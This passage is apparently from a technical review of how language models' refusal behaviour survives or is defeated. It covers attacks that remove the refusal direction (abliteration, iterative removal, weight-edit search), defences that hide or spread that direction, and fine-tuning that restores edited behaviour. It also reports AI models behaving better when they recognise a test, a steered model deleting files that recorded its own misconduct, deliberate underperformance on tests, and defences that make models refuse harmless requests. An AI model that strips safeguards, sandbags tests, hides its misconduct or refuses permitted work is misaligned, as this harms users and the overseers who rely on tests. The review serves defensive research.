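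The last column combines perturbations of the token embeddings with perturbations of later activations, so we can't credit the improvement to latent training alone. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone, and adding perturbations of later activations gave the best average robustness. Compared with plain refusal training, the combined method needed nine times as many passes through the model, and a rival method that searches for attack prompts during training needed more than 6,000 times as many. The Llama-3 model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

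The method also removed backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that switch on harmful behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five backdoored models without giving the training algorithm the triggers. DPO alone removed little of the bad behaviour in most of them, but DPO with latent perturbations worked in all five. In one model, a harmlessness score for answers to prompts containing the trigger rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO alone and to +2.78 with the perturbations added. The inner step can apparently find a state close to the one the trigger would produce.

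Several of the text attacks were adaptive in that they searched for prompts that worked on the defended model itself. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not attack the trained models' refusals through their activations. They also didn't study how the models had changed inside, and they say their results support but don't confirm the idea that the training removes the circuits behind bad behaviour. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the method was sensitive to the choice of data, layers and ε. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation the method needs by running the attack on a smaller stand-in that keeps only the most important MLP neurons.

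### How a defence can concentrate refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, supplied a test on activations. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two further-trained versions, one trained with perturbed token embeddings and one with perturbations to the residual stream at the fourth layer. They computed a separate refusal direction for each model, removed it at every layer, and gave the model 520 harmful requests:

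| Training | Requests refused after removal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% |
| Original safety training only | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% |
| With perturbed latent activations | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% |

Latent training evidently didn't help here. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it made the model more vulnerable, but this is less certain, because the 3.5-point difference from the original model is only about 1.4 standard errors. The advantage of embedding-level training is much clearer.

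The researchers had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over many directions. To check, they computed the difference in activations between paired harmful and harmless requests, then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that accounted for most of the variation among these differences. The top two directions accounted for 74% of the variation after latent training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-level training. Most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share rose from 5% to 20%.

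Removing the latent-trained model's refusal direction also did the most damage in all three models. But the latent-trained model withstood removal of the original model's direction somewhat better than the other two did. An attacker who reused the original model's direction would therefore find the latent-trained model more robust, while one who computed a new direction from it would get a more effective direction than the other two models provide.

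A possible explanation is that resisting a push of limited length is a different task from resisting the removal of a direction. Suppose harmless requests average 3 along the refusal direction, harmful ones average 8, and the model refuses above 5.5. A push of 3 lowers a typical harmful request to 5, so the model answers it. Training can prevent this by raising the harmful average to 12, because the same push then lowers it only to 9. But removing the direction sets the value to 0 whether it started at 8 or 12, and the stronger signal makes the direction easier for an attacker to estimate accurately. Training against limited pushes could therefore reward concentrating the refusal signal in one direction, which makes removal effective.

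This would explain why the latent-trained model yields such an effective direction. However, Abbas and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless activations overlapped more after latent training when plotted along their two main directions of variation, which fits this explanation less well. Their study also covers only one older model and the untargeted version of the method, with a single perturbed layer. When Yu and colleagues tested the targeted version on Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction produced harmful answers to 45.0% of requests, compared with 53.3% for the original model. This improvement is small, and again much smaller than the method's improvement against text attacks.

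### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues' own method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), replaces the search for δ with a fixed kind of damage. While the model processes a harmful request, the method sometimes subtracts r, the difference-of-means vector for refusal, at each layer. This moves an average harmful request to where an average harmless one lies, and the model has to refuse anyway. With p for the probability of subtracting r, the loss is

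loss = −p log P(refusal | h − r) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | h) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Fine-tuning changes the activations, so Yu and colleagues recompute r every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This requires no gradient search. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method needs 50% more forward passes and no extra backward passes, whereas latent adversarial training needs 11 times as many of both.

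They then removed the refusal direction from the finished models and counted harmful answers:

| Model | Original | Refusal training alone | ReFAT | ReFAT, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 5.2% |

After ReFAT training, removing the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate by less than three percentage points over the rate without any attack. Training on the same data without simulating the removal gave hardly any protection, so the protection came from the simulation. ReFAT also helped against text attacks, which supports the idea that these attacks act partly through the refusal direction. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of requests rewritten by another model from 29.9% to 11.5%. Some attacks still worked, including ones that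 led the model to answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction r from more varied text.

The model probably doesn't learn to restore the missing signal, because the training subtracts r at every layer, so anything a later layer wrote back along r would be subtracted again at the next layer. The model does better if it bases refusal on other features, which would spread refusal out or move it elsewhere.

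Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, use a variation that could teach real repair. Their method, DeepRefusal, decides at random where to remove the refusal direction d during training:

h′ = h − QM · d(d·h)

Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token at that layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the direction is removed only when both are 1. Some layers after a removal are therefore intact and could write the direction back. Xie and colleagues describe this as forcing the model to rebuild refusal, and report that it reduced the success of six attacks by about 95% across four model families.

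The drop in successful attacks doesn't show that any layer rebuilds the signal. Xie and colleagues computed d only once, before training, because recomputed directions were unstable, so the model could also satisfy the training objective by moving refusal to a direction that the training never removes. Removing d at a single layer, in the model before and after training, could distinguish between these explanations. If more of d returned in later layers after training, the model would have learned to compensate by rebuilding the signal.

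Researchers have also added simulated removal to other defences. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences against harmful fine-tuning often failed when an attacker removed the refusal direction from the weights, an attack known as abliteration. Their abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) simulates this attack during training. It gave only partial protection, reducing the success of abliteration, of supplying the start of the answer, and of the two together by 10–20%.

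### Longer refusals and training at weak layers

Ordinary refusals are short and alike, which might be why one direction can control so many of them. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the refusals themselves, without perturbing any activations. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each with an answer that gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help and explains why, together with 5,711 harmless examples. They then removed the refusal direction:

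| Model | Ordinary refusals, before → after | Extended refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The attack lowered refusal by at most about 9 points after the new training, compared with 78 to 80 points before it. Abu Shairah and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence once, by recomputing the direction for each defended model. They tried candidates from every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

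There is some evidence that refusal did spread. Removing the direction damaged the defended models' other abilities more than it damaged the original models', which suggests that the direction also carried information for other tasks. The defended Llama model's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the original's fell by less than one point. Only 89.1% of the defended model's answers were coherent after the removal, and a judge might count an incoherent answer as safe. But even if the judge counted every incoherent answer as a refusal, around 82% of the model's answers were coherent refusals.

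Part of the protection may still come from making refusal harder to find in the activations. At the end of a harmful prompt, an ordinary chat model is about to write something like "I cannot", so its activations there contain a lot of information about refusal. After the new training, the model starts with a neutral overview instead and refuses several sentences later. A direction computed at the end of the prompt may miss some of what produces that refusal. It isn't known whether the later refusal has a single direction of its own.

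For layer-wise adversarial patch training, Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases in which perturbing a model's activations at one layer had turned a safe answer into a harmful one. For each training case, they added new random noise at that layer and trained the model to give its original safe answer. After 20 training steps, they blended the new weights with the old ones to keep the model's accuracy on a test of common sense within five points of the original.

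The average success rate at the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours fell from 57% to 22% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B improved more, from 40% to 19%, so the method doesn't depend on earlier safety training. Training moved the most vulnerable layer in the three instruction-tuned models, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen. The averages after training are taken around the new layer, so they account for an attacker who changes layers. However, the test again used random perturbations, which are weaker than gradient-based ones. The models may also have just become less sensitive to noise, which would be passive robustness.

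### Edits that hide the refusal direction

Several defences from 2026 leave refusal largely unchanged and interfere with how attackers measure it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) repurposes a small number of MLP neurons that normally contribute little. On a harmful request, these neurons add a large vector, the decoy, at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who computes the usual difference of means then measures mostly the decoy.

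Suppose the true difference is 5 along the refusal direction and the decoy adds 20 at right angles to it. The cosine between the attacker's direction and the refusal direction is

5 / √(5² + 20²) = 0.24

Removing the attacker's direction leaves 94% of the refusal signal wherever the stream carries that signal without the decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for attackers who remove several directions at once. The protection weakens as attackers remove more directions, because a decoy with a fixed total strength has to cover them all.

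The edit takes about two minutes on one GPU. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the rate of harmful answers after an ordinary removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. Random decoys reduced it only to 72.3%, so the decoys have to be optimised to mislead the attacker. In some models, overwriting the chosen neurons worked better than adding the decoy to what they already did. Muhamed and colleagues say these models compensate for the lost neurons, but they deliberately chose neurons with little influence, so there may have been little to compensate for.

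Truong's *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases* describes a related defence, which replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and corrects the weights that act on them so that the model behaves as before. When an attack removed the estimated refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal score was only 2.16 points better with the defence than without it. In Gemma-2-9B, the defence reduced the attack's effect on the score by 14.70 points, but it also reduced the model's usefulness more than it did in Llama.

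*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) is the most interesting case for compensation, because it trains one layer to cancel another. A "bait" added to one layer distorts the signal that an attacker would measure, and a "recovery" component in the next layer restores the stream. The training penalises the remaining error, with h for the stream after the recovery layer:

error = |h(defended) − h(original)|² / |h(original)|²

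Across four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, an automated search for damaging weight edits reduced the average refusal rate to 16.25% without the defence, but only to 71.75% with it. The search allowed only edits that left the model's behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. A later layer can evidently learn to cancel a perturbation from the layer before it. But the recovery layer learns to cancel the bait, a known part of the model, and its training doesn't require it to cancel a vector that an attacker adds. The threat model also assumes that the attacker estimates the direction in the usual way.

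Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, use training to make the refusal direction harder to measure. They define the separability of harmful and harmless requests along the estimated direction as

separability = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

and train the model to reduce it while still refusing and answering the same requests as before. Since the model continues to tell the two kinds of request apart, the information must remain somewhere in its activations. INSEP therefore conceals refusal from attackers who compare averages, and may also spread it out, but the separability measure can't show how widely.

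### Attackers who adapt

An attack that works on the original model may fail on a defended one only because the attacker's information is out of date. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes another defence based on deception, takes up the criticism that evaluations mislead unless the attacker works out the attack anew on the defended model. Recomputing the refusal direction once is the minimum. Muhamed and colleagues went further with an attacker who removes a direction, measures what still separates harmful from harmless requests, removes that as well, and continues for up to eight rounds. They also used an automated search over weight edits. The harmful-answer rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

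| Defence | One removal | Automated search | Worst of eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not given |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | not given |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

Circuit Breakers and RepBend are training methods that reshape how the model represents harmful content. The decoy result in the last column comes from a version with more varied decoys. Under repeated removal, the trained defences do little better than the edit that only hides the direction, and all four tested this way gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. The attack becomes more effective over successive rounds, which suggests that refusal in these models depends on several directions that an attacker can find one after another. Each removal also damages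 the model. ReFAT's score on a ten-point test of conversation fell from 7.37 to 4.01 after eight rounds, and the decoy model's fell to 5.82.

A low rate of harmful answers may also mean that the defence has made the model refuse almost everything. Muhamed and colleagues gave each model harmless requests that sound dangerous and recorded how many it answered, shown here in brackets after the harmful-answer rate for one removal:

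| Model | No defence | Latent adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% (94.8%) | 6.8% (20.8%) | 4.4% (60.4%) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% (98.0%) | 0.0% (0.4%) | 0.0% (90.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% (94.8%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 8.4% (97.2%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% (80.4%) | 0.0% (51.2%) | 7.4% (77.6%) |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% (94.0%) | 4.2% (63.6%) | 57.6% (96.0%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% (96.8%) | 59.2% (84.4%) | 52.9% (95.6%) |

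After latent adversarial training, Yi and Qwen3 answered almost none of the harmless requests and their conversation scores collapsed, which undermines their apparently perfect resistance to attacks. The training gave little protection to GLM-4, which remained willing to help. ReFAT worked better overall. It protected Qwen3 and Yi well with little effect on their answers to harmless requests, but it failed in Mistral and GLM-4.

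Muhamed and colleagues' Llama-3 figures for latent training conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who reported a harmful-answer rate of 45.0% after removal and found that the model answered 98.0% of similar harmless requests. Both groups used publicly released models, but perhaps different versions. If the versions differed, the one Muhamed and colleagues tested may have given few harmful answers because it refused requests indiscriminately.

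Brugere and colleagues provide the broadest comparison so far, with seven defences, five attacks and eight models of up to 14 billion parameters. They score harmfulness from 0 to 1 and check separately whether the answers are coherent. In Qwen2.5-7B:

| Defence | Harm after one removal | Harm after automated search | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% |
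| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 87% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% |

With the refusal aliases, nearly half of the model's answers were incoherent, so their apparent position as the safest defence may be misleading. ReFAT gave almost no protection, although it did well on Qwen3-8B in the other comparison. The two comparisons differ in both base models and tuning. Brugere and colleagues used each method's published settings, while Muhamed and colleagues tried three to five configurations per model. Most of the defences that Brugere and colleagues did tune improved considerably, so the untuned results may understate what the defences can do.

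Brugere and colleagues rank the defences by the product of one minus the average harm, the worst of three measures of answer quality, and the share of the MMLU score that the model retains. Averaged over the eight models, INSEP scored 0.80, ART 0.56, latent adversarial training 0.52, no defence 0.47 and ReFAT 0.39. In Qwen3-14B, one of the two largest models they tested, latent adversarial training did clearly better than no defence (0.56 against 0.34), so its weak results in Llama-2 don't hold for every model.

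INSEP's lead needs more testing by other groups. Its inventors designed the comparison, and the prompts from which their attackers estimated the refusal direction largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, though they report that the defence also held against an attacker with entirely different prompts. They didn't test an attacker who uses gradients to optimise a new direction on the defended model. That would be the natural test, because INSEP works by making averages uninformative and gradient optimisation doesn't depend on them. For text attacks, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) already uses a similar test, training a separate attacker model against each combination of model and defence.

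## Fine-tuning after an edit: behaviour that returns by another route

Suppose a developer removes the refusal direction from a model's weights, and a user then fine-tunes the model on ordinary data. If the model starts refusing again, fine-tuning has compensated for the edit. Unlike self-repair, this compensation happens during training. Gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the training loss, and those changes may happen to offset the edit.

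### Writing an edit into the weights

The formula for removing a direction d permanently needs only one addition here, a factor a that sets the strength of the edit. It applies to every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, namely the token embedding, the attention output matrices and the second matrix of each MLP:

W′ = W − a · d(dᵀW)

Each entry of the row vector dᵀW measures how strongly one of the matrix's inputs pushes the stream along d. The edit sets this row to zero when a = 1 and only shrinks it when a is between 0 and 1. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the direction instead, but this can't produce a behaviour unless the model already writes something along d. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the input, so one can't build it into these matrices, whose output depends on their input.

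Glass and colleagues made two such edits to five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One reduced refusal and the other shortened answers. For refusal, they removed the direction completely from three Llama models but only weakened it in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, by different amounts in different layers.

They then trained all the weights of the edited models in two ways. For SFT, they used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's examples contain refusals, which would be around 260 of those used. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they took prompts from an Anthropic dataset and scored the models' answers with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

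### How much of the behaviour came back

Glass and colleagues measured the refusal rate R on 100 harmful prompts and defined

preservation = (R before the edit − R after training) / (R before the edit − R after the edit)

A score of 1 means that the edit is as effective as before the training, and 0 means that the refusal rate is back where it started. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit lowered refusal from 0.96 to 0.01, and SFT brought it back to 0.51. Preservation is therefore (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47, so the edit lost 53% of its effect. The last column below shows the refusal rate of the same models when they went through SFT without any edit:

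| Model | Before edit | After edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF | Preservation after SFT | SFT, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.79 |

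On average, SFT removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect and RLHF removed 2%. Some of the effect remained in SOLAR after SFT, although its negative score suggests otherwise. SFT also made the unedited SOLAR refuse more, and the edited model still refused 17 points less often than that one.

The brevity edit survived better on average, with a preservation of 0.73 after SFT and 1.03 after RLHF. The SFT average is misleading because the three Llama models kept the whole effect or more, while Qwen3-14B scored 0.29 and SOLAR −0.03. Glass and colleagues didn't report answer lengths for unedited models after SFT, so we can't tell whether the training would have lengthened SOLAR's answers anyway. RLHF alone shortened the unedited models' answers from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens, so the gap between edited and unedited models shrank from 47.1 to 36.5 tokens, although the preservation score suggests no loss.

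The SFT and RLHF runs differed in too many ways to show whether RLHF itself preserves edits better than SFT. SFT trained the model directly on the text of refusals. RLHF gave it only prompts and applied the reward to answers the model wrote itself, and a model that refuses 1% of harmful requests seldom writes a refusal for the reward to reinforce. The RLHF runs also used a different dataset, fewer than half as many training steps and a tenth of the learning rate. Any of these could explain the difference in results, and Glass and colleagues explicitly decline to compare the two as methods.

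### How much of the edit came back

The simplest explanation for the return of refusal would be that training restored the deleted weights. Glass and colleagues tested this with a recovery ratio. With |dᵀW| for the length of the row dᵀW, it is

recovery = (|dᵀW| after training − |dᵀW| after the edit) / (|dᵀW| before the edit − |dᵀW| after the edit)

A ratio of 1 would mean the matrices write along d as strongly as they originally did. Across all 20 runs, the ratio averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.02. The refusal edits followed by SFT lost most of their effect on behaviour, yet even their ratio averaged only 0.010.

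Training changed the weights along d almost three times as much as along random directions. But in the models where the edit had removed the direction completely, the new row had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the original one, so very little of the change rebuilt the old weights. By a separate measure, training never cancelled more than 0.79% of the whole edit.

Glass and colleagues conclude that the edit stayed in place and the models recovered by other pathways. The measurements support the first claim better than the second. Fine-tuning generally makes small changes to weights. Along random directions, it changed them by an average of 0.55% of their original size, so it was unlikely to restore an entire row. But a small change may be enough to restore the refusal signal.

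For example, suppose that dᵀW originally has length 10, and that a harmful request gives the matrix an input z of length 1 whose cosine with dᵀW is 0.02. The matrix writes 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 along d. After the edit, it writes nothing along d. Further training then gives dᵀW a new value, a row of length 0.2 that points exactly along z, so the matrix again writes 0.2 for this request. The recovery ratio is 0.2 / 10 = 0.02, and the cosine between the new row and the old one is also 0.02. By both measures the edit is almost intact, but the request produces as much of the refusal signal as it did before the edit.

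These numbers are invented, and we don't know whether this happened in the real models. We could check by measuring how far their activations extend along d after the training, or by removing d again. If removing it again made refusal disappear, the model would still depend on the old direction. Glass and colleagues predict that refusal wouldn't disappear, but they didn't test this.

### New pathways, old circuits or new lessons

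The most likely reason that refusal returned at all is that the training data contained about 260 refusals. An edited model gives these answers a low probability, so they have a high loss and produce large updates. The Llama results fit this explanation, since the brevity edits to Llama survived SFT on data that contained little to oppose them. Qwen3-14B and SOLAR fit it less well, because they lost most of the brevity edit too. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the number of refusals in the data. Training the same edited models without the refusals would show how much of the recovery depends on them.

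This explains why the training favoured refusal, but not how it produced the new refusals. Training may have built a new mechanism or strengthened circuits the model already had. An earlier version of the study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, favours the first account and concludes that fine-tuning "develops alternate pathways". In the later paper, Glass and colleagues say they can't distinguish the two.

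Fine-tuning seems more likely to have reused existing circuits than to have built new ones. Some 260 examples is very little to build a new mechanism from, and other components of refusal can survive the removal of a single direction. The two models in which Glass and colleagues had only weakened the direction also recovered the most refusal, as one would expect if training strengthened what was left. But those two come from different model families than the other three, which could equally explain the difference. If training did reuse old circuits, the result would resemble the backup heads in GPT-2 small, except that training would have brought the circuits into use. Extended-refusal training and refusal feature training are designed to make refusal similarly independent of d.

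Refusal that returns after an edit may also be less durable than the original. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts from a Llama 3 8B model with its refusal direction removed and trains safe behaviour back in, guided by probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's activations). Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations then raised one version's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The added safety may have been a small update that later training easily overrode, but nobody has tested this.

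### Training with a vector switched on

In the experiments so far, researchers edited the model before training it. They can also perturb a model throughout training and remove the perturbation afterwards, which shows more directly how the weights adapt to it. In preventative steering, they add a vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning on data that would teach the trait. After they remove the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

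This result could have two causes. Suppose a model's level of a trait is w + e, where w comes from the weights and e from the added vector. The trait is at level 5 in the training data, and w starts at 0. Without the vector, training raises w to 5. With e = 5, the model already matches the data, so w stays at 0 and the weights don't compensate. With e = 8, training lowers w to −3 to cancel the excess, and removing the vector then leaves the trait at −3, below where it started.

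Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this cancelling in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers, which raised its score for an "evil" persona to 91.7 out of 100. When they applied the vector during training, the score afterwards was 33.3. They also continued training a model that had already acquired the persona, and its score ended 61.0 points lower with the vector than without it. If the vector had only prevented the weights from learning the trait, it should have left an existing trait unchanged.

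The gradients also support this. Training normally pushed activations further along the trait direction, but it pushed them back when the vector was added. A random vector of the same length made training push back even more strongly, along the random vector's own direction, but the model still acquired 98% of the trait. So gradient descent can oppose a constant perturbation even if the perturbation is meaningless, but this protects against a trait only if the vector represents that trait. This opposition explains only part of the protection, because removing that component of the gradient weakened the protection without eliminating it.

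Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found a similar effect with harmless data. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on correct medical answers, which don't teach sycophancy or hallucination. With preventative steering, the scores for both traits fell from their normal levels to about zero. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the weights to counteract the vector.

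Models don't always learn to cancel a vector that is added during training. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, trained models with added vectors that pointed from a model's own answers towards the reference answers in its training data. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 59.1% to as much as 64.1% when tested without the vectors. Ordinary training moved the activations along the vector, towards the reference answers, while training with the vector on moved them almost at right angles to it (cosine −0.05). The model also did worse if the vector stayed on during the test, whereas a model that had learned to cancel the vector should have done best with it on.

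The difference may be due to the vectors' strength, since those in this study may have supplied roughly what the training required, like e = 5 in the example. But the two groups also used different vectors and tasks. One could test this explanation by increasing the strength of a single vector and looking for the point at which the weights begin to move against it.

The adaptation also affects behaviour that the vector wasn't meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate. At the highest steering strength, hallucination scores remained at 70% or above, but the success rate of harmful requests fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, and steering prevented much of that damage.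 A sycophancy vector produced smaller changes, and in Llama harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. Each result comes from a single run.

### Training with a concept removed

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as removing the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations during training, in both the forward pass and the gradient calculation. The model can't use the concept to fit the data, so training should find another solution. In the paper's nine comparisons, preventative steering was better on average than concept ablation at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one, though the uncertainty was large.

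Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied this kind of removal to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Removing four directions at each of several layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow task, so the removal may have stopped it from learning bad advice at all.

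Nadaf then left the activations alone and prevented the matrices that write to the stream from changing along the same directions. This had no effect. 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Even when a matrix's weights along a direction stay fixed, it can write more along that direction if earlier layers change its input. Training could have revived refusal this way in the models where Glass and colleagues only weakened the direction, and their recovery ratio would not have detected it.

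Steering away from a trait during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona vector during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction. This is the reverse of preventative steering, but the evidence comes from only one training run per condition.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) gives the clearest case of behaviour returning by another route. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a penalty that applied whenever any of 20 sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 moved in the direction associated with misalignment. After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were incoherent. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty.

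Ustaomeroglu and Qu first checked whether later layers had learned to work around the blocked features. Misalignment still returned when they froze every layer after layer 20, so those layers didn't need to change. When the retrained model wrote its answer with its layer 20 activations replaced by the original model's, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal must have been present by that layer. They then searched that layer again and found other features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower during long training. The original features may have changed their meaning, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked this only by confirming that the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well.

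## What compensation means for steering as an oversight tool

Developers, government institutes and outside auditors also perturb models to find behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. If later layers offset the perturbation, the model behaves as before, and its overseers may wrongly conclude that it has no hidden behaviour.

### Steering against awareness of a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safe in every test it recognises. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes signs of a test in the task from those in the environment. If users set the same tasks as the testers, an odd-looking task will seem just as suspicious in deployment, so the test still predicts how the model will behave there. Signs in the testing environment matter more because they are absent in deployment.

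Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to remove the awareness itself. Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. They steered against these vectors at every token position while the model worked through scenarios that gave it a reason and an opportunity to misbehave:

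| Scenarios | Model mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective vectors | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention testing less often, but most vectors led to misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer, and some led to none. In one scenario, the steered model deleted files that recorded its own misconduct. Without steering, it had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, so unstated awareness of being tested may have influenced the refusal. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

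Anthropic used the same kind of test again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It also steered against the model's awareness of being graded, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness, and the effect on safety behaviour differed between models.

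### Holding a deployed model to a trait

Steering can also run permanently in a deployed model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to use steering vectors, among other methods, to make the model less effective at helping users develop competing frontier models, without telling them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and reports that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism. Such requests now go visibly to an older model. The plan provides no evidence of how well the steering would have worked.

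Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects refusal in *PatchBench*. They collected harmful requests that open models had answered, 50 for each model, and wrote 19 variants of each request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. They then used four methods to steer four models towards refusal. The models refused between 18% and 40% of these prompts without steering, and between 59% and 96% with it, depending on the model and method. Steering can therefore make a model refuse much more often, but it has a drawback, described below.

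### Noise as a test for underperformance

Overseers also want to know what a model is capable of, but a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) looks for sandbagging by adding random noise to the model's weights, which disturbs the activations at every layer. The noise should make a model that isn't sandbagging do worse, but a sandbagging model may improve if the noise disrupts whatever makes it underperform.

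In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Tice and colleagues told models to give mostly wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps, repeated this with five random draws, and computed

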